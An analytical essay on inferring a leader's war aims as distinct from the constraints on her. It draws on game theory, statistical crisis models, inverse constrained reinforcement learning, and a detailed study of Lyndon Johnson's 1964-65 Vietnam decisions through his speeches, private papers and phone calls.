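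A limit on the resources available to a leader can explain any single choice that the leader's reluctance to use them can explain. The analyst only has to set the limit at the amount the chosen option required. No other option within that limit would have achieved more, because a leader who weighed resources against results would have taken it instead.

The reverse doesn't always work. If gradual escalation had a military value of 4 instead of 5, the president would still choose it, since 4 is more than 2. But the prime minister would prefer holding at any price above 2/3 and full war at any price below 5/6. Those ranges cover every price, so he would never escalate gradually. A leader who did would have to be working under a cap, minding each extra unit of cost more than the last, or valuing the options differently from the generals.

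The standard method avoids this problem because its limit applies to average cost and the agent may act at random. With an average cap of 5, the president's best policy would be to launch a full war with a probability of one in six and otherwise escalate gradually, which costs 5/6 × 4 + 1/6 × 10 = 5 on average. Limiting the average makes sense for a delivery robot that repeats its route thousands of times, but no parliament intends its limit as an average.

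Being unable to do something and being reluctant to do it can explain all of a leader's past choices equally well, yet lead to different advice later. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a traveller who always takes a detour with a reward of 9 over a short route with a reward of 10. The short route may be blocked, or the traveller may dislike it enough to subtract 2 from its reward, leaving 8. If the detour's reward then falls to 7, a traveller who merely disliked the short route would switch to it, while one who could not use it would stay on the detour.

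For an AI war planner, the difference matters most with outcomes like civilian deaths. Suppose a leader refuses any strike expected to kill more than 20 civilians. A planner whose reward function only subtracts a fixed weight for each death will sooner or later find a target valuable enough to justify killing 60. A planner could also make the opposite mistake by learning only the cap, and would then treat 19 deaths as no worse than none.

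### Preferences and strategies

In *Actors and Preferences in International Relations* (Frieden 1999), the political scientist Jeffry Frieden warned his field against confusing what actors want with what they do to get it. Wikisum's *Frieden*, a set of graduate students' notes, summarises the distinction. Preferences come first and concern outcomes. Strategies are how actors pursue the best outcome they think they can get, given their circumstances and what others want. An actor's "revealed preference" therefore mixes true preferences with strategy and constraints.

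In Frieden's terms, gradual escalation is a strategy the three leaders share, and none of them has to like it for its own sake. A planner that inferred from the president's choices that gradual escalation was the aim would keep recommending it after parliament had dropped its limit.

Frieden's remedy is to derive preferences from a theory. O'Mahoney (2015), in *Why Did They Do That?*, illustrates this with an analyst who assumes that firms want profits and knows how a tariff affects a firm's profits. The analyst can then work out whether the firm wants the tariff. O'Mahoney objects that the conclusion is only as sound as the assumption about profits. This objection is stronger against theories of war, because leaders' goals vary more than firms' do. Someone who assumed that every leader values getting her province back as much as the generals do would be wrong about the chancellor from the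 start.

Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, calls it conceptually impossible in game theory to define what a leader wants as whatever her choices show. That definition would be simpler, but one difficulty is that a game needs payoffs for the outcomes players avoid as well as for the ones they reach.

### Estimating payoffs from crises

Lewis and Schultz (2003), in *Revealing Preferences*, tried to use statistics to estimate governments' payoffs from how international crises ended. Their method starts with a simple game in which one state decides whether to threaten another. If it does, the target concedes or resists. If the target resists, the challenger backs down or stands firm. Each state has a payoff for each of the four possible outcomes.

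*Knowing One's Future Preferences* (Bas, Signorino and Whang, 2013) uses Lewis and Schultz's data for 1919 to 1931. In 2,094 of the 2,187 observations, nobody made a threat. The other 93 were crises. The target conceded in 44 of them, the challenger backed down in 12, and the challenger stood firm in 37.

Each payoff has a part that depends on facts anyone can look up, such as military strength, and a private part that only the government concerned can see. The analyst assumes that the private parts follow a known distribution, usually a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At the challenger's last move, if its private payoffs are news even to itself, the probability of standing firm is

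Φ((S − B) / √2),

where S and B are the average payoffs from standing firm and backing down, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Challengers stood firm in 37 of the 49 cases in which they met resistance, or 76 per cent. The term inside Φ must then be about 0.69, so S − B is about 1.

This rough estimate treats all challengers as alike and gives only the difference between their payoffs from war and from backing down. That difference could be the same for a government that expected to do well out of a war and one that dreaded the humiliation of backing down. The full method also uses the earlier moves, because these depend on how each outcome compares with the status quo. It also lets the payoffs vary with facts about each state, and the analyst decides beforehand which facts can affect which payoffs. In Bas and colleagues' version, an alliance between the two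 states affects the payoffs when the target concedes, while relative military strength affects the payoffs from standing firm. Lewis and Schultz acknowledge that analysts generally need several such restrictions to determine the payoffs.

These restrictions can be wrong. Much work on crises assumes that leaders, especially elected ones, suffer politically at home if they back down from a public threat. O'Mahoney recounts that the historian Marc Trachtenberg looked for leaders who had been motivated by this risk and found none in the cases he studied.

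Lewis and Schultz also assume that governments know throughout a crisis how they will value its possible endings, which is doubtful if leaders form some of their preferences during the crisis. Bas and colleagues relax this assumption with a parameter, ρ, the correlation between a challenger's private payoffs at its first move and at its last. If ρ is 1, the government knows its future preferences completely, and the target can learn something from its threat about whether it will fight. If ρ is 0, the government's preferences at its first move are unrelated to those behind its final decision, so the target learns nothing from the threat. Bas and colleagues treat ρ as something to estimate from data.

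None of this separates intent from constraint. In the game, the challenger can always fight, so a government whose parliament had forbidden war would look like one that placed a low value on fighting. An analyst could add parliament to the list of facts, but would have to decide which payoff it affects. The estimates also describe how governments in general behaved in 93 crises, rather than any one leader.

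*A Statistical Model of the Ultimatum Game* (Ramsay and Signorino, 2009) includes a limit on what a player can offer. One player proposes how to divide a prize, and the other accepts or refuses. The proposer's ideal offer balances keeping more of the prize against the risk of refusal, but the proposer can't offer less than nothing or more than the whole. An offer between those limits is therefore the ideal one, while an offer at a limit shows only that the ideal was there or beyond it.

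The same would be true of a president's peace offers if her parliament let her give up at most a third of a province. If she offers a tenth, the analyst can take that as the offer she thought best, but if she offers exactly a third, she might have been willing to give up half. An analyst who doesn't know the limit would take the offer of a third as the one she thought best too.

### Weighing evidence about reasons

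Historians have evidence of what leaders wanted beyond the choices they made, but some scholars doubt that this evidence helps. O'Mahoney quotes Frieden's claim that preferences are "unobservable independent of outcomes", and others who deny that any evidence could settle a person's real motives. O'Mahoney accepts that nobody can look inside another person's mind, but he points out that no empirical claim is certain and that people routinely judge one another's intentions with a good deal of success. He finds it especially odd to build a theory on preferences and then refuse to look for evidence of them.

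He himself proposes preferring the reason that best explains several unrelated kinds of evidence, a test philosophers of science call consilience. For a leader, the evidence is what she said, what else she did, and what her situation gave her an incentive to do. Each kind of evidence is weak alone. A leader may sign a ceasefire as a step towards peace or to rest her troops before attacking again. But if she also sends home her reserves and tells both her allies and her generals that the war is over, it becomes much more likely that she wants peace.

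Their papers could show how the three leaders differed. The president's might show her asking for plans for a full war and complaining about parliament. The prime minister's might show him working through the political drawbacks of each option, and the chancellor's might show her rejecting full war before anybody had mentioned its drawbacks.

O'Mahoney does not think people tell the truth more often in private, since someone writing to a colleague or a spouse also wants to make an impression. He would accept a stated reason until specific evidence contradicts it. The Holy Roman Emperor Charles V publicly justified a war against two Protestant states as punishment for breaking the peace, but he told his sister in a letter that this was a pretext to divide his enemies and that the real issue was religion. The letter is good evidence because it explains why he would have lied to everyone else.

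An analyst who follows this rule will too readily believe leaders who claim to have been constrained. The chancellor might well tell generals who want a bigger war that "Parliament would never allow it," because that is a convenient way to end the argument without anyone having to defend the decision. An analyst should look for some sign that a leader tested the limit, or at least resented it, before accepting that it held her back.

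Statements from before and after a limit appeared are particularly useful. O'Mahoney describes David Broockman's study of American business groups and Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. A letter from the period seemed to show that business supported a version of the programme. Broockman compared statements made in different circumstances, including some from before the Democrats' landslide victory in 1964, and concluded that business had opposed Medicare altogether. The groups' preferences had stayed the same, but they had changed strategy and put forward an alternative to water down the bill.

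Inferring reasons from other actions is riskier, because the constraints may differ. In 1994 President Bill Clinton said that the United States was invading Haiti to restore democracy. The historian Philippe Girard doubted this, partly because Clinton had not acted to restore democracy in other countries. But Clinton may have wanted democracy elsewhere and had no practical way of bringing it about. Girard has stronger evidence from the Dominican Republic, where the United States had accepted a fraudulent election in return for help with the embargo on Haiti. This suggests that it was willing to trade democracy for other things it wanted.

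### Learning constraints from behaviour

Computer scientists can infer constraints using a method called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Unlike ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, it takes the rewards as known and looks for constraints that would explain the behaviour. Liu and colleagues explain that researchers assumed the rewards were known because many combinations of rewards and constraints could explain the same behaviour.

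*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an early method for inferring the limits on a person's choices from their behaviour. A program compares what the person did with what a noisily rational person would have done without limits, then adds the limit that makes the observed behaviour most probable. It repeats this until another limit would make little difference.

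Applied to the three leaders, the program might take the generals' values of 2, 5 and 9 as the rewards. Under the usual rule, the probability of each option is proportional to e raised to its reward. With every option open, the probability of gradual escalation is

e⁵ / (e² + e⁵ + e⁹) = 0.018.

If the program rules out full war, the probability rises to e⁵ / (e² + e⁵) = 0.95. Ruling out holding as well would raise it only to 1, so the program stops and reports that full war was off limits.

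That is right for the president but wrong for the prime minister and the chancellor. The prime minister was free to wage full war but thought the drawbacks were too great, and the chancellor didn't want it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would produce the opposite error, a finding that the president cared little for full war. The errors differ because each method explains the absence of full war by whatever it leaves free to vary.

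Recent work still relies mainly on known rewards. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a program that generates slight variations on an expert's behaviour that would have earned a higher reward. Because the expert didn't choose these, the program treats them as evidence of a limit. In simulated robot-control tasks, this recovered limits better than earlier methods that also learned from fixed data, and no robot had to break the limits first. But the program needs the right rewards to tell which variations would have been better, and nobody knows those rewards for a war leader. The paper considers unknown rewards only as an additional case.

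Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to learn preferences and limits together by observing people who want different things but face the same limits. They simulated two kinds of traveller crossing a small grid, one that liked grass and one that liked rocks. Neither could enter water. From ten journeys by each kind of traveller, mixed together without labels, their program correctly marked the water as forbidden. It also marked as forbidden some ordinary squares that weren't on anyone's way.

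A historian could compare successive presidents of one country in the same way. If a hawk, a dove and a president who cared mostly about trade all stopped short of the same border, the border looks like a limit on what they were able to do. But it is easy to repeat the program's mistake here, because perhaps none of them had any reason to cross the border. A country also has few presidents during any one conflict, and the limits may change from one president to the next.

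A limit that an AI learns from one leader's behavior can also reflect what her forces could do. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that methods that infer constraints from behavior tend to learn the situations from which an agent could no longer avoid failure, which is a larger set than the failures themselves.

Suppose a president keeps her army 50 kilometres from a rival's border because one of her columns could travel that far towards it before she could stop it. A planner that learned "stay 50 kilometres away" would still follow that rule after better communications let her stop a column within 10 kilometres.

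*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, treats limits as part of the rewards. The accompanying post, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, describes this as equivalent to learning the limits separately for a broad class of constraints. That is convenient for imitating an expert whose circumstances stay the same, but a planner advising a leader after a limit has gone needs to know what she valued apart from it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that learned rewards carry over reliably to new constraints and new conditions only if they match the true rewards except for an added constant.

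### Whether fear is a limit or part of the aim

So far, the president has faced a parliament that could stop her. Leaders who could order a full war also hold back because they fear losing office or drawing in a rival power, as Lyndon Johnson feared both Congress and China over Vietnam. Scholars can reasonably disagree about whether such fear is a constraint on a leader or part of what she wants.

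One answer is that staying in office is an aim like any other. O'Mahoney cites Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who built a theory of foreign policy on the assumption that leaders want to remain in power. On this view, a leader weighs votes against territory much as she weighs soldiers' lives against it, and the minimum-terms formula can count lost votes among the losses from fighting. Anyone who left her desire to stay in office out of an account of her values would predict her decisions wrongly.

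The other answer is that a war aim is something a leader wants the war to bring about, and few leaders would say they were fighting to be re-elected. On this view, voters are an obstacle to the leader, like a mountain range, and without them she would do what she had wanted all along. The desire for office also varies. O'Mahoney notes that a well-known study of the US Congress explained members' behaviour by their wish for re-election, but its author thought this explanation depended on members wanting a career in Washington, which was unusual before the Civil War.

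What a leader wanted is sometimes hard to separate from what she was able to do, because she may accept a political limit in order to achieve her war aim. A president may fear losing an election mainly because her opponent would give up the province at stake in the war. Her restraint before the vote is then part of her effort to win the war.

The two answers can lead a planner to different advice once the election is over. If the election was only a limit, the planner should drop the cap and recommend full war, which has the highest military value. If she weighs political cost as the prime minister does, the planner should first work out how much of that cost has gone. Assuming lost votes made up the same share of every option's political cost, full war becomes the best choice only if that share was more than a sixth. If she valued military success only for the votes it would bring, success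 is now worth nothing to her, and the planner should recommend holding the line or ending the war. If she still holds back after the vote, the election was probably not the only thing stopping her.

If an AI planner treated staying in office as one of the president's aims, it would have a reason to time an offensive for the week before the election. Many officers would rightly refuse to plan on that basis. But a planner that ignored the election would keep proposing operations that she turns down. The AI could instead show separately how much each plan would hurt her politically and leave her to weigh that.

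The threat of a rival intervening usually fades instead of ending on a known date. Suppose, using the generals' figures and ignoring other losses, that full war is worth 4 more to the president than gradual escalation. If she counts a war with the rival as a loss of 200, she should hold back until the chance of intervention falls below 4/200, or 2 per cent. A planner that had recorded her restraint as a cap, such as "no full war while the rival has troops on the border", would recommend full war on the day the troops left, even if there was still a 5 per cent chance that they would return.

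An observer can't infer the figure of 200 from her past restraint. If she held back when the chance of intervention was 30 per cent, that shows only that she counts war with the rival as a loss of more than 4/0.3, or about 13. If the chance then falls to 5 per cent, she should go to full war if she puts the loss at 14, but not if she puts it at 200.

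## Vietnam: what speeches, private papers and choices each show

For many weeks of 1964 and 1965, the American records on Vietnam are full enough for an analyst to compare what President Lyndon Johnson's government announced, what its officials told one another and what Johnson ordered. The analyst can then check whether all three point to the same aims, which historians can seldom do.

In 1964 the United States was supporting South Vietnam against the Viet Cong, Communist insurgents whom North Vietnam directed and supplied. McNamara, the defence secretary, later commissioned a secret history of American policy, now known as the Pentagon Papers. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the history, gave most of it to newspapers in 1971, and the government declassified the rest by 2011. Johnson recorded many of his telephone calls. His library released two of the most revealing, from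 May 1964, only in 1997, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *LBJ Viewed Vietnam in '64 as 'Damn Mess,' Tapes Show*.

| | Stated aims | Private papers and calls | Choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1964** | March: an independent, non-Communist South Vietnam | May: Johnson doubts that Vietnam is worth fighting for | Aid, advisers, covert raids on the North and one round of air strikes |
| **February to April 1965** | 7 April: independence for South Vietnam, nothing for the United States | 24 March: an official gives avoiding humiliation a weight of 70 per cent | Sustained bombing of the North; Marines land and then get a combat role |
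| **June and July 1965** | 28 July: more troops, to keep America's word | Johnson sees no plan for victory; George Ball of the State Department urges him to cut his losses | 44 American and allied battalions, without calling up the reserves |

### Stated aims

The wording of the official aim stayed the same as the war grew. In March 1964 officials wrote that the United States sought an independent, non-Communist South Vietnam, which need not become a Western ally. VIU's *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam, 1964* (1964) reproduces their two main reasons. They argued that if South Vietnam fell, its neighbours would fall too or come to terms with Communism, and that the rest of the world saw the conflict as a test of whether America could help a country defeat a Communist insurgency. On 27 August 1965 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1965), the heads of the armed services, still took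 their objective from the March 1964 policy, although the government now planned to have about 175,000 troops in Vietnam.

Johnson said much the same in public. In a speech at Johns Hopkins University on 7 April 1965, he said that the objective was South Vietnam's independence, that America wanted nothing for itself, and that people from Berlin to Thailand relied on American promises. On 28 July, when he announced an increase in troops from 75,000 to 125,000, he again warned that nobody would trust those promises if the United States were driven out.

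An AI trained on these speeches would learn most of the aims that officials discussed in private, but not how much weight they gave each one. Since Johnson called South Vietnam's independence the objective, the AI would probably give that the most weight. It would then advise him to refuse any settlement that put independence at risk.

The speeches are also a poor guide to what the government was about to do. The New York Times concluded from the Pentagon Papers that the administration began planning for open war in spring 1964, a year before it publicly revealed how deeply it was involved. On 6 April 1965, the day before the Johns Hopkins speech, an order recorded Johnson's decision to let the Marines fight and instructed officials to avoid any appearance of a sudden change in policy.

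Johnson chose his public reasons carefully. In a February 1964 phone call quoted by Alpha History, he asked McNamara to add two minutes on Vietnam to a speech. McNamara replied that the problem was what to say. Johnson then dictated a passage in which he cited a commitment to Vietnamese freedom and warned of falling dominoes on one side and a third world war on the other. He may have believed all of it, but he was composing an argument for a middle course.

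### McNaughton's percentages

John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, assigned percentages to US aims in Vietnam in a first draft for McNamara dated 24 March 1965. He gave 70 per cent to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage America's reputation as a guarantor, 20 per cent to keeping South Vietnam and the territory next to it out of Chinese hands, and 10 per cent to a better, freer life for the South Vietnamese. He expressly denied that the aim was to help a friend. Hostos' *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam* (1965) reproduces the draft in full.

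These numbers are not enough to determine a policy, even though they resemble the weights in a reward function. Ball and McNamara both worried about humiliation but gave Johnson opposite advice. On 1 July Ball argued that once the United States had committed itself heavily, it could not stop short of its full objectives without humiliation. He judged humiliation more likely than success, in a passage quoted in Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*. McNamara wrote later that month that the conditions of a withdrawal would almost certainly be humiliating.

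Some invented probabilities show how much depends on these beliefs. Suppose a planner scores each option by adding up the weights of the aims it achieves. Expanding the war achieves all three aims if it succeeds and none if it fails, while leaving soon can at best avoid humiliation. An optimist gives expansion a 60 per cent chance of success and leaving a 10 per cent chance of avoiding humiliation. A pessimist like Ball puts these chances at 25 and 50 per cent. The last two rows reverse the weights, giving 70 per cent to the freedom of the South Vietnamese and 10 per cent to reputation, as someone who had read only the speeches might.

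| | Leave soon | Expand the war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **McNaughton's weights, optimist** | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.60 |
| **McNaughton's weights, pessimist** | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.25 |
| **Reversed weights, optimist** | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.60 |
| **Reversed weights, pessimist** | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.25 |

The optimist should expand the war under either set of weights, but the pessimist should leave under McNaughton's weights and expand only under the reversed ones. A planner that learned its weights from speeches would therefore have recommended expanding the war, against Ball's advice, even if its forecast was as pessimistic as his.

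The list has no entry for American deaths, money or the risk of war with China, so a planner that maximised it would send any number of troops for a slightly better chance of avoiding humiliation. McNaughton dealt with these concerns elsewhere in the draft. He listed "flash points" that might widen the war, such as a first air battle with Chinese fighters. He also described a "trilemma" in which efforts inside South Vietnam would probably fail to prevent a collapse, but the US government had rejected all three remedies. It feared that heavier bombing would set off a wider war, that large troop deployments would repeat the French defeat in Vietnam or the war in Korea, and that a negotiated exit would be humiliating.

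McNaughton also used the word "aim" loosely. He gave the South Vietnamese people's lives a weight of 10 per cent, then called progress inside South Vietnam "our main aim". The two statements are consistent if he saw that progress as a way to protect America's reputation, but a program that extracted aims from the text could easily miss that link.

It is also unclear whether the percentages were stable. According to Time's *Pentagon Papers*, McNamara approved a statement by McNaughton in January 1965 that the real goal was to contain China. Two months later, McNaughton gave China only 20 per cent. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought that protecting America's reputation was part of containing China, in which case the categories overlap. Ferrell History's *American Goals* (2017) includes another of his lists, without a date or percentages, in which reputation also comes first.

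All these numbers and rankings are McNaughton's. His colleagues often used the word "humiliation" that spring, so they probably shared his main concern, but nothing in the draft shows that Johnson would have accepted his weights of 70, 20 and 10. McNaughton wanted the United States to emerge as a "good doctor" that had kept its promises and taken risks, even if the patient died. If the effort was failing, he suggested, the Americans might use the next coup in Saigon, or an outburst against them by the government there, as a chance to leave. A planner with his weights would look closely at that plan, because it might protect America's reputation with little loss. Johnson had already heard a version of it and disliked it, which suggests that he weighed the options differently.

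### Johnson on the telephone

That version came from Senator Richard Russell, an old friend of Johnson's who chaired the Armed Services Committee. In *Lyndon Johnson and Richard Russell on 27 May 1964*, a call in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, Russell proposed getting a man into power in Saigon who would ask the Americans to go. Johnson thought this would look very bad to the world. He still opposed it a year later. In *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 21 June 1965*, he called it "the Russell plan" and said he didn't think the United States could leave, given its treaty and everything it had said.

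But Johnson sounded reluctant to go to war. Later on the morning of his call with Russell, he asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, "What the hell is Vietnam worth to me?", according to *Lyndon Johnson and McGeorge Bundy on 27 May 1964*. He said he didn't think it was worth fighting for and didn't think he could get out. He also expected China to enter the war, although he told Russell that his advisers did not expect this.

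Johnson also feared the consequences at home. When he suggested to Russell that Congress would impeach a president who ran out, Russell disagreed. Johnson also said that the Republicans would make a political issue of Vietnam, and Russell replied that it was the only one they had. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *LBJ's Viet Words Return to Haunt Him* swaps the speakers of these last two remarks. The error matters for inferring Johnson's aims, because the transcript shows that he brought up the politics himself.

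An AI that learned only from these calls would conclude that Johnson placed little value on South Vietnam but dreaded the consequences of leaving it. It would advise him to look for a respectable exit. It would struggle to predict that within 14 months he would commit the United States to a large ground war.

The calls, too, are an imperfect record of private belief. In *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 10 June 1965*, Johnson described sending more troops as a "holding action", in the hope that the enemy would change its mind during the monsoon. In much of that passage, he was rehearsing what Maxwell Taylor, the ambassador to South Vietnam, should tell senators the next morning. But he then broke off to ask McNamara whether that wasn't really what they were trying to do, and McNamara agreed. Johnson added that nobody thought even 150,000 troops would end the war.

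In the same call, Johnson asked McNamara how far they would go, and McNamara said he didn't know. Johnson guessed they might go much further if the enemy killed a thousand Americans the next day than if it killed four. On the bargaining account, deaths should affect a leader's terms only through what they imply about the future. Johnson may have meant that a massacre would rally the public behind a bigger war, or that he would want to hit back. Either way, he expected events to determine how much he would commit.

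Johnson later gave a firmer account of the decision. In *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, an extract from his memoirs, he wrote that he had been convinced retreat would open the path to a third world war. The importance he gave Vietnam may have grown as he committed himself to defending it, as the students' priorities shifted in the job-offer experiment. But he had already told Bundy in 1964 that if you ran from the Communists, they might chase you into your own kitchen. He seems to have believed both that Vietnam was worth little and that losing it was dangerous, and to have left the first belief out of his memoirs.

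### What the choices show by themselves

Johnson's orders look more determined than his phone calls. In March 1965 the United States began Rolling Thunder, a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam, and 3,500 Marines landed at Da Nang on 8 March to guard the air base. On 1 and 2 April Johnson sent two more Marine battalions and approved a more active role for them. In mid-July he approved a force of 44 battalions, ten of them from allied countries.

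Johnson did this despite discouraging forecasts. The New York Times noted that U.S. intelligence agencies did not expect the bombing to stop North Vietnam's support for the Viet Cong. On 2 April the CIA's director, John McCone, warned that combat troops would get mired in a war they could not win. An analyst who assumed that Johnson believed these forecasts would have to explain why he went ahead.

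Johnson may have kept fighting because he valued success very highly. Suppose another year of war does a president 20 units of harm and has a 20 per cent chance of success. If leaving does him no harm, he should fight only if success is worth more than 20/0.2 = 100 units to him. But suppose leaving now would do 25 units of harm to his reputation and political support, and another year of fighting would at least delay that harm. He should then fight for the year even if success is worth nothing to him. Both presidents would order the war to continue, so Johnson's orders don't show which one he resembled, but his phone calls suggest he was closer to the second.

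The options Johnson refused are also evidence of his aims. He would not withdraw, and he would not drastically expand the bombing because it might bring China into the war. *'I Made Mistakes' (2019)*, a history of McNamara's Vietnam policy, says that McNamara wanted a tax increase and a call-up of the reserves to go with the troops, and that Johnson chose to escalate without either. Johnson's large programme of domestic reform was passing through Congress that summer, and a debate about paying for a war could have endangered it. He may have valued the war less than his reforms, or he may have thought that Congress would not give him both.

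An AI trained only on Johnson's choices would advise him to add whatever troops would prevent a collapse, avoid provoking China and never ask for a tax increase. That advice would have predicted his decisions fairly well for two years. By the time the Pentagon Papers described the troop decision, the United States had 525,000 troops in Vietnam. But in early 1968, after a large Communist offensive, the military asked for about 206,000 more, and Johnson refused most of them. On 31 March he restricted the bombing and announced that he would not run for re-election. His earlier choices alone gave little indication of when he would stop escalating.

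### One troop order and several objectives

*Phase I in the Build-Up of U.S. Forces*, the Pentagon Papers study of the 1965 troop decision, concludes that the debate was about strategy but "more basically, a debate over objectives". In the spring, most officials wanted to deny the Viet Cong victory. American troops would hold enclaves on the coast while the bombing wore down the North. By the summer, the aim was to defeat the enemy in the South, and troops would find and destroy its forces. Once officials had ruled out both leaving and stalemate, a force of 44 battalions made more sense to them than one of 17.

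The stated aim of an independent, non-Communist South Vietnam did not change during this debate, so on a charitable reading officials changed only the means of achieving it. By June the bombing had failed to bring North Vietnam to talks, the Viet Cong had destroyed some of the South's best units, and another government in Saigon had collapsed. It no longer looked possible to deny the Communists victory with troops based on the coast. But the new objective committed the United States to a much bigger effort with no obvious limit. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 4*, nobody had considered a plan for American ground troops to take the offensive against the Viet Cong before the Marines were requested that February.

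Not everyone accepted the new objective, either. McNamara (1965), in *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, set out three options: cut losses, hold on with about 75,000 troops, or expand the war. He recommended expansion to persuade the Communists that they couldn't win and obtain a favourable settlement. The Joint Chiefs wanted to defeat the Viet Cong and extend Saigon's control over the whole country. Henry Cabot Lodge, who had replaced Taylor as ambassador, wrote to Johnson on 31 August that a settlement was unlikely and that a good "outcome" would be enough. He would have been satisfied if the Viet Cong had retreated into the hills or stopped fighting without signing anything.

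A single choice can fit several combinations of values and limits, and all these aims fit the decision to send 44 battalions. But they would have led to different advice later. If fighting had died down in 1966 without an agreement, an AI planner that had learned Lodge's aim would have recommended declaring success. One that had learned the Joint Chiefs' aim would have recommended pursuing the Viet Cong into the hills, and one that had learned McNamara's might have recommended keeping up the pressure until North Vietnam negotiated.

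It is uncertain which of these aims Johnson held. *Phase I* admits that it is not clear what he and McNamara expected, but finds many signs that both were prepared for a long war. It is based on the defence secretary's files, which gave little access to Johnson's private reasoning. In *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*, the president asked whether the United States could have any assurance of winning, even with everything it had. McNamara's reply referred to winning "in the limited way we define win".

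McNamara's position had changed quickly. On 10 June he told Johnson that he had a "very definite limitation on commitment in mind" and recommended five more battalions where the military wanted ten. In *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 30 June 1965*, he cited the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 as a lesson in using too little force. Two days later he said that the full 44 battalions was close to the minimum required. Bad news from Vietnam explains some of this change, but the change also shows that a leader or adviser can sincerely describe a firm limit and abandon it within three weeks.

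### Three historians' readings

Leslie Gelb, who directed the Pentagon Papers project, and Richard Betts argue in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that American presidents consistently aimed to prevent a Communist victory, and that each did roughly the minimum that seemed necessary at the time. Gelb and Betts think the presidents mostly knew that their measures were unlikely to win the war, but chose a middle course because both defeat and a much larger war looked worse.

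Johnson's phone calls support much of Gelb and Betts's account. He was pessimistic before he escalated, so false hopes of victory can't explain his decision. He also rejected options at both ends of the range. Evidence that he was willing to lose South Vietnam if someone else took the blame would count against their account. His response to Russell's plan suggests that he wasn't, but he objected to how leaving would look and said little about South Vietnam itself.

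Ellsberg's 1971 essay on the "stalemate machine" gave a more political version. He argued that presidents followed two rules. They would not lose South Vietnam to the Communists before the next election, and they would avoid unpopular steps, such as sending ground troops, unless the first rule required them. Together, the rules produce escalation in steps just large enough to postpone defeat.

Ellsberg's account fits the spring of 1964 well. Johnson told Russell that McNamara had hoped to buy time and "get by until November", when Johnson faced the voters. The account fits 1965 less well, because Johnson had won by a landslide and the next presidential election was four years away. If an election had been the only thing keeping him in Vietnam, he could have withdrawn then. His vice president, Hubert Humphrey, made that argument in a February 1965 memo, calling 1965 the year of minimum political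 risk for the administration. Johnson then excluded him from discussions of Vietnam for months. Ellsberg could answer that there is always another election, and that Democrats remembered how Republicans had blamed Truman for "losing" China in 1949. Evidence that the electoral calendar still shaped the timing or scale of Johnson's decisions after 1964 would strengthen this answer.

In *Choosing War* (1999), Fredrik Logevall argues that Johnson had real alternatives and chose war anyway, partly because he feared for his own reputation. Senior Democrats in the Senate and many allied governments doubted the war was worth fighting. Mike Mansfield, the majority leader, wanted to explore a neutral Vietnam, and Russell told Johnson that Frank Church wished America could get out. The public was not demanding a war. In a Gallup poll of spring 1964, 63 per cent of respondents said they had given Vietnam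 little or no attention.

Bundy's advice before the meeting of 2 July also fits Logevall's argument. He recommended that Johnson "listen hard" to Ball and then reject his proposal, which makes the debate sound like a formality. But this was Bundy's plan for the meeting, not necessarily Johnson's. Johnson told McNamara that morning that reading the proposals had depressed him, and he asked questions he might not have asked if he had already decided.

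Logevall's evidence that Johnson could have left Vietnam is stronger than his evidence that Johnson knew it. If Johnson believed that Congress would impeach him for leaving, that belief restrained him whether or not Russell was right. An analyst trying to learn his values would want to know whether he checked it. Johnson did ask Russell, who said no, but Johnson then said that everybody he talked to except one senator wanted him to go in. He may have discounted Russell's view because he thought it was wrong, or because he cared more about looking weak than he wanted to admit.

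The three accounts agree that Johnson wanted to avoid defeat. They differ about why, and the reason affects what a planner should have told him. If he feared for national security, it should have looked for evidence that Southeast Asia could withstand the loss. If he feared the voters, it should have told him to leave soon after an election. If he feared for his own standing, it should have looked for an exit that he could present as somebody else's decision, though he had already refused the most obvious one. On balance, the record supports Gelb and Betts on Johnson's aim, and Logevall on how much freedom he had in pursuing it. It provides much weaker evidence of how he ranked his reasons, because the three fears favored the same choice in almost every decision he made.

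### Nixon and the "decent interval"

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969 and promised peace with honour. He withdrew American troops gradually while his adviser Henry Kissinger negotiated with North Vietnam. Under the agreement of January 1973, the last American troops left, but a large North Vietnamese army stayed in the South. North Vietnamese forces captured Saigon on 30 April 1975.

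Historians disagree about whether Nixon expected the agreement to last. Jeffrey Kimball and Ken Hughes argue that by the early 1970s he and Kissinger would settle for a "decent interval", a delay long enough that people would not blame the United States for South Vietnam's collapse. In the margin of his briefing papers for a secret 1971 trip to China, Kissinger wrote that the United States wanted such an interval. On 3 August 1972 a White House tape recorded Nixon doubting that South Vietnam could ever survive. Kissinger replied that they needed a formula to hold things together for a year or two.

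Nixon and Kissinger said afterwards that they had meant to enforce the 1973 Paris agreement with air power, but that Congress and the Watergate scandal prevented them. In private letters, Nixon had promised South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, that he would respond with full force if the North broke the agreement. The historian Larry Berman also thinks Nixon planned to keep bombing, but doubts that he expected real peace. Berman sees the agreement as a way to make an indefinite air war acceptable to the public.

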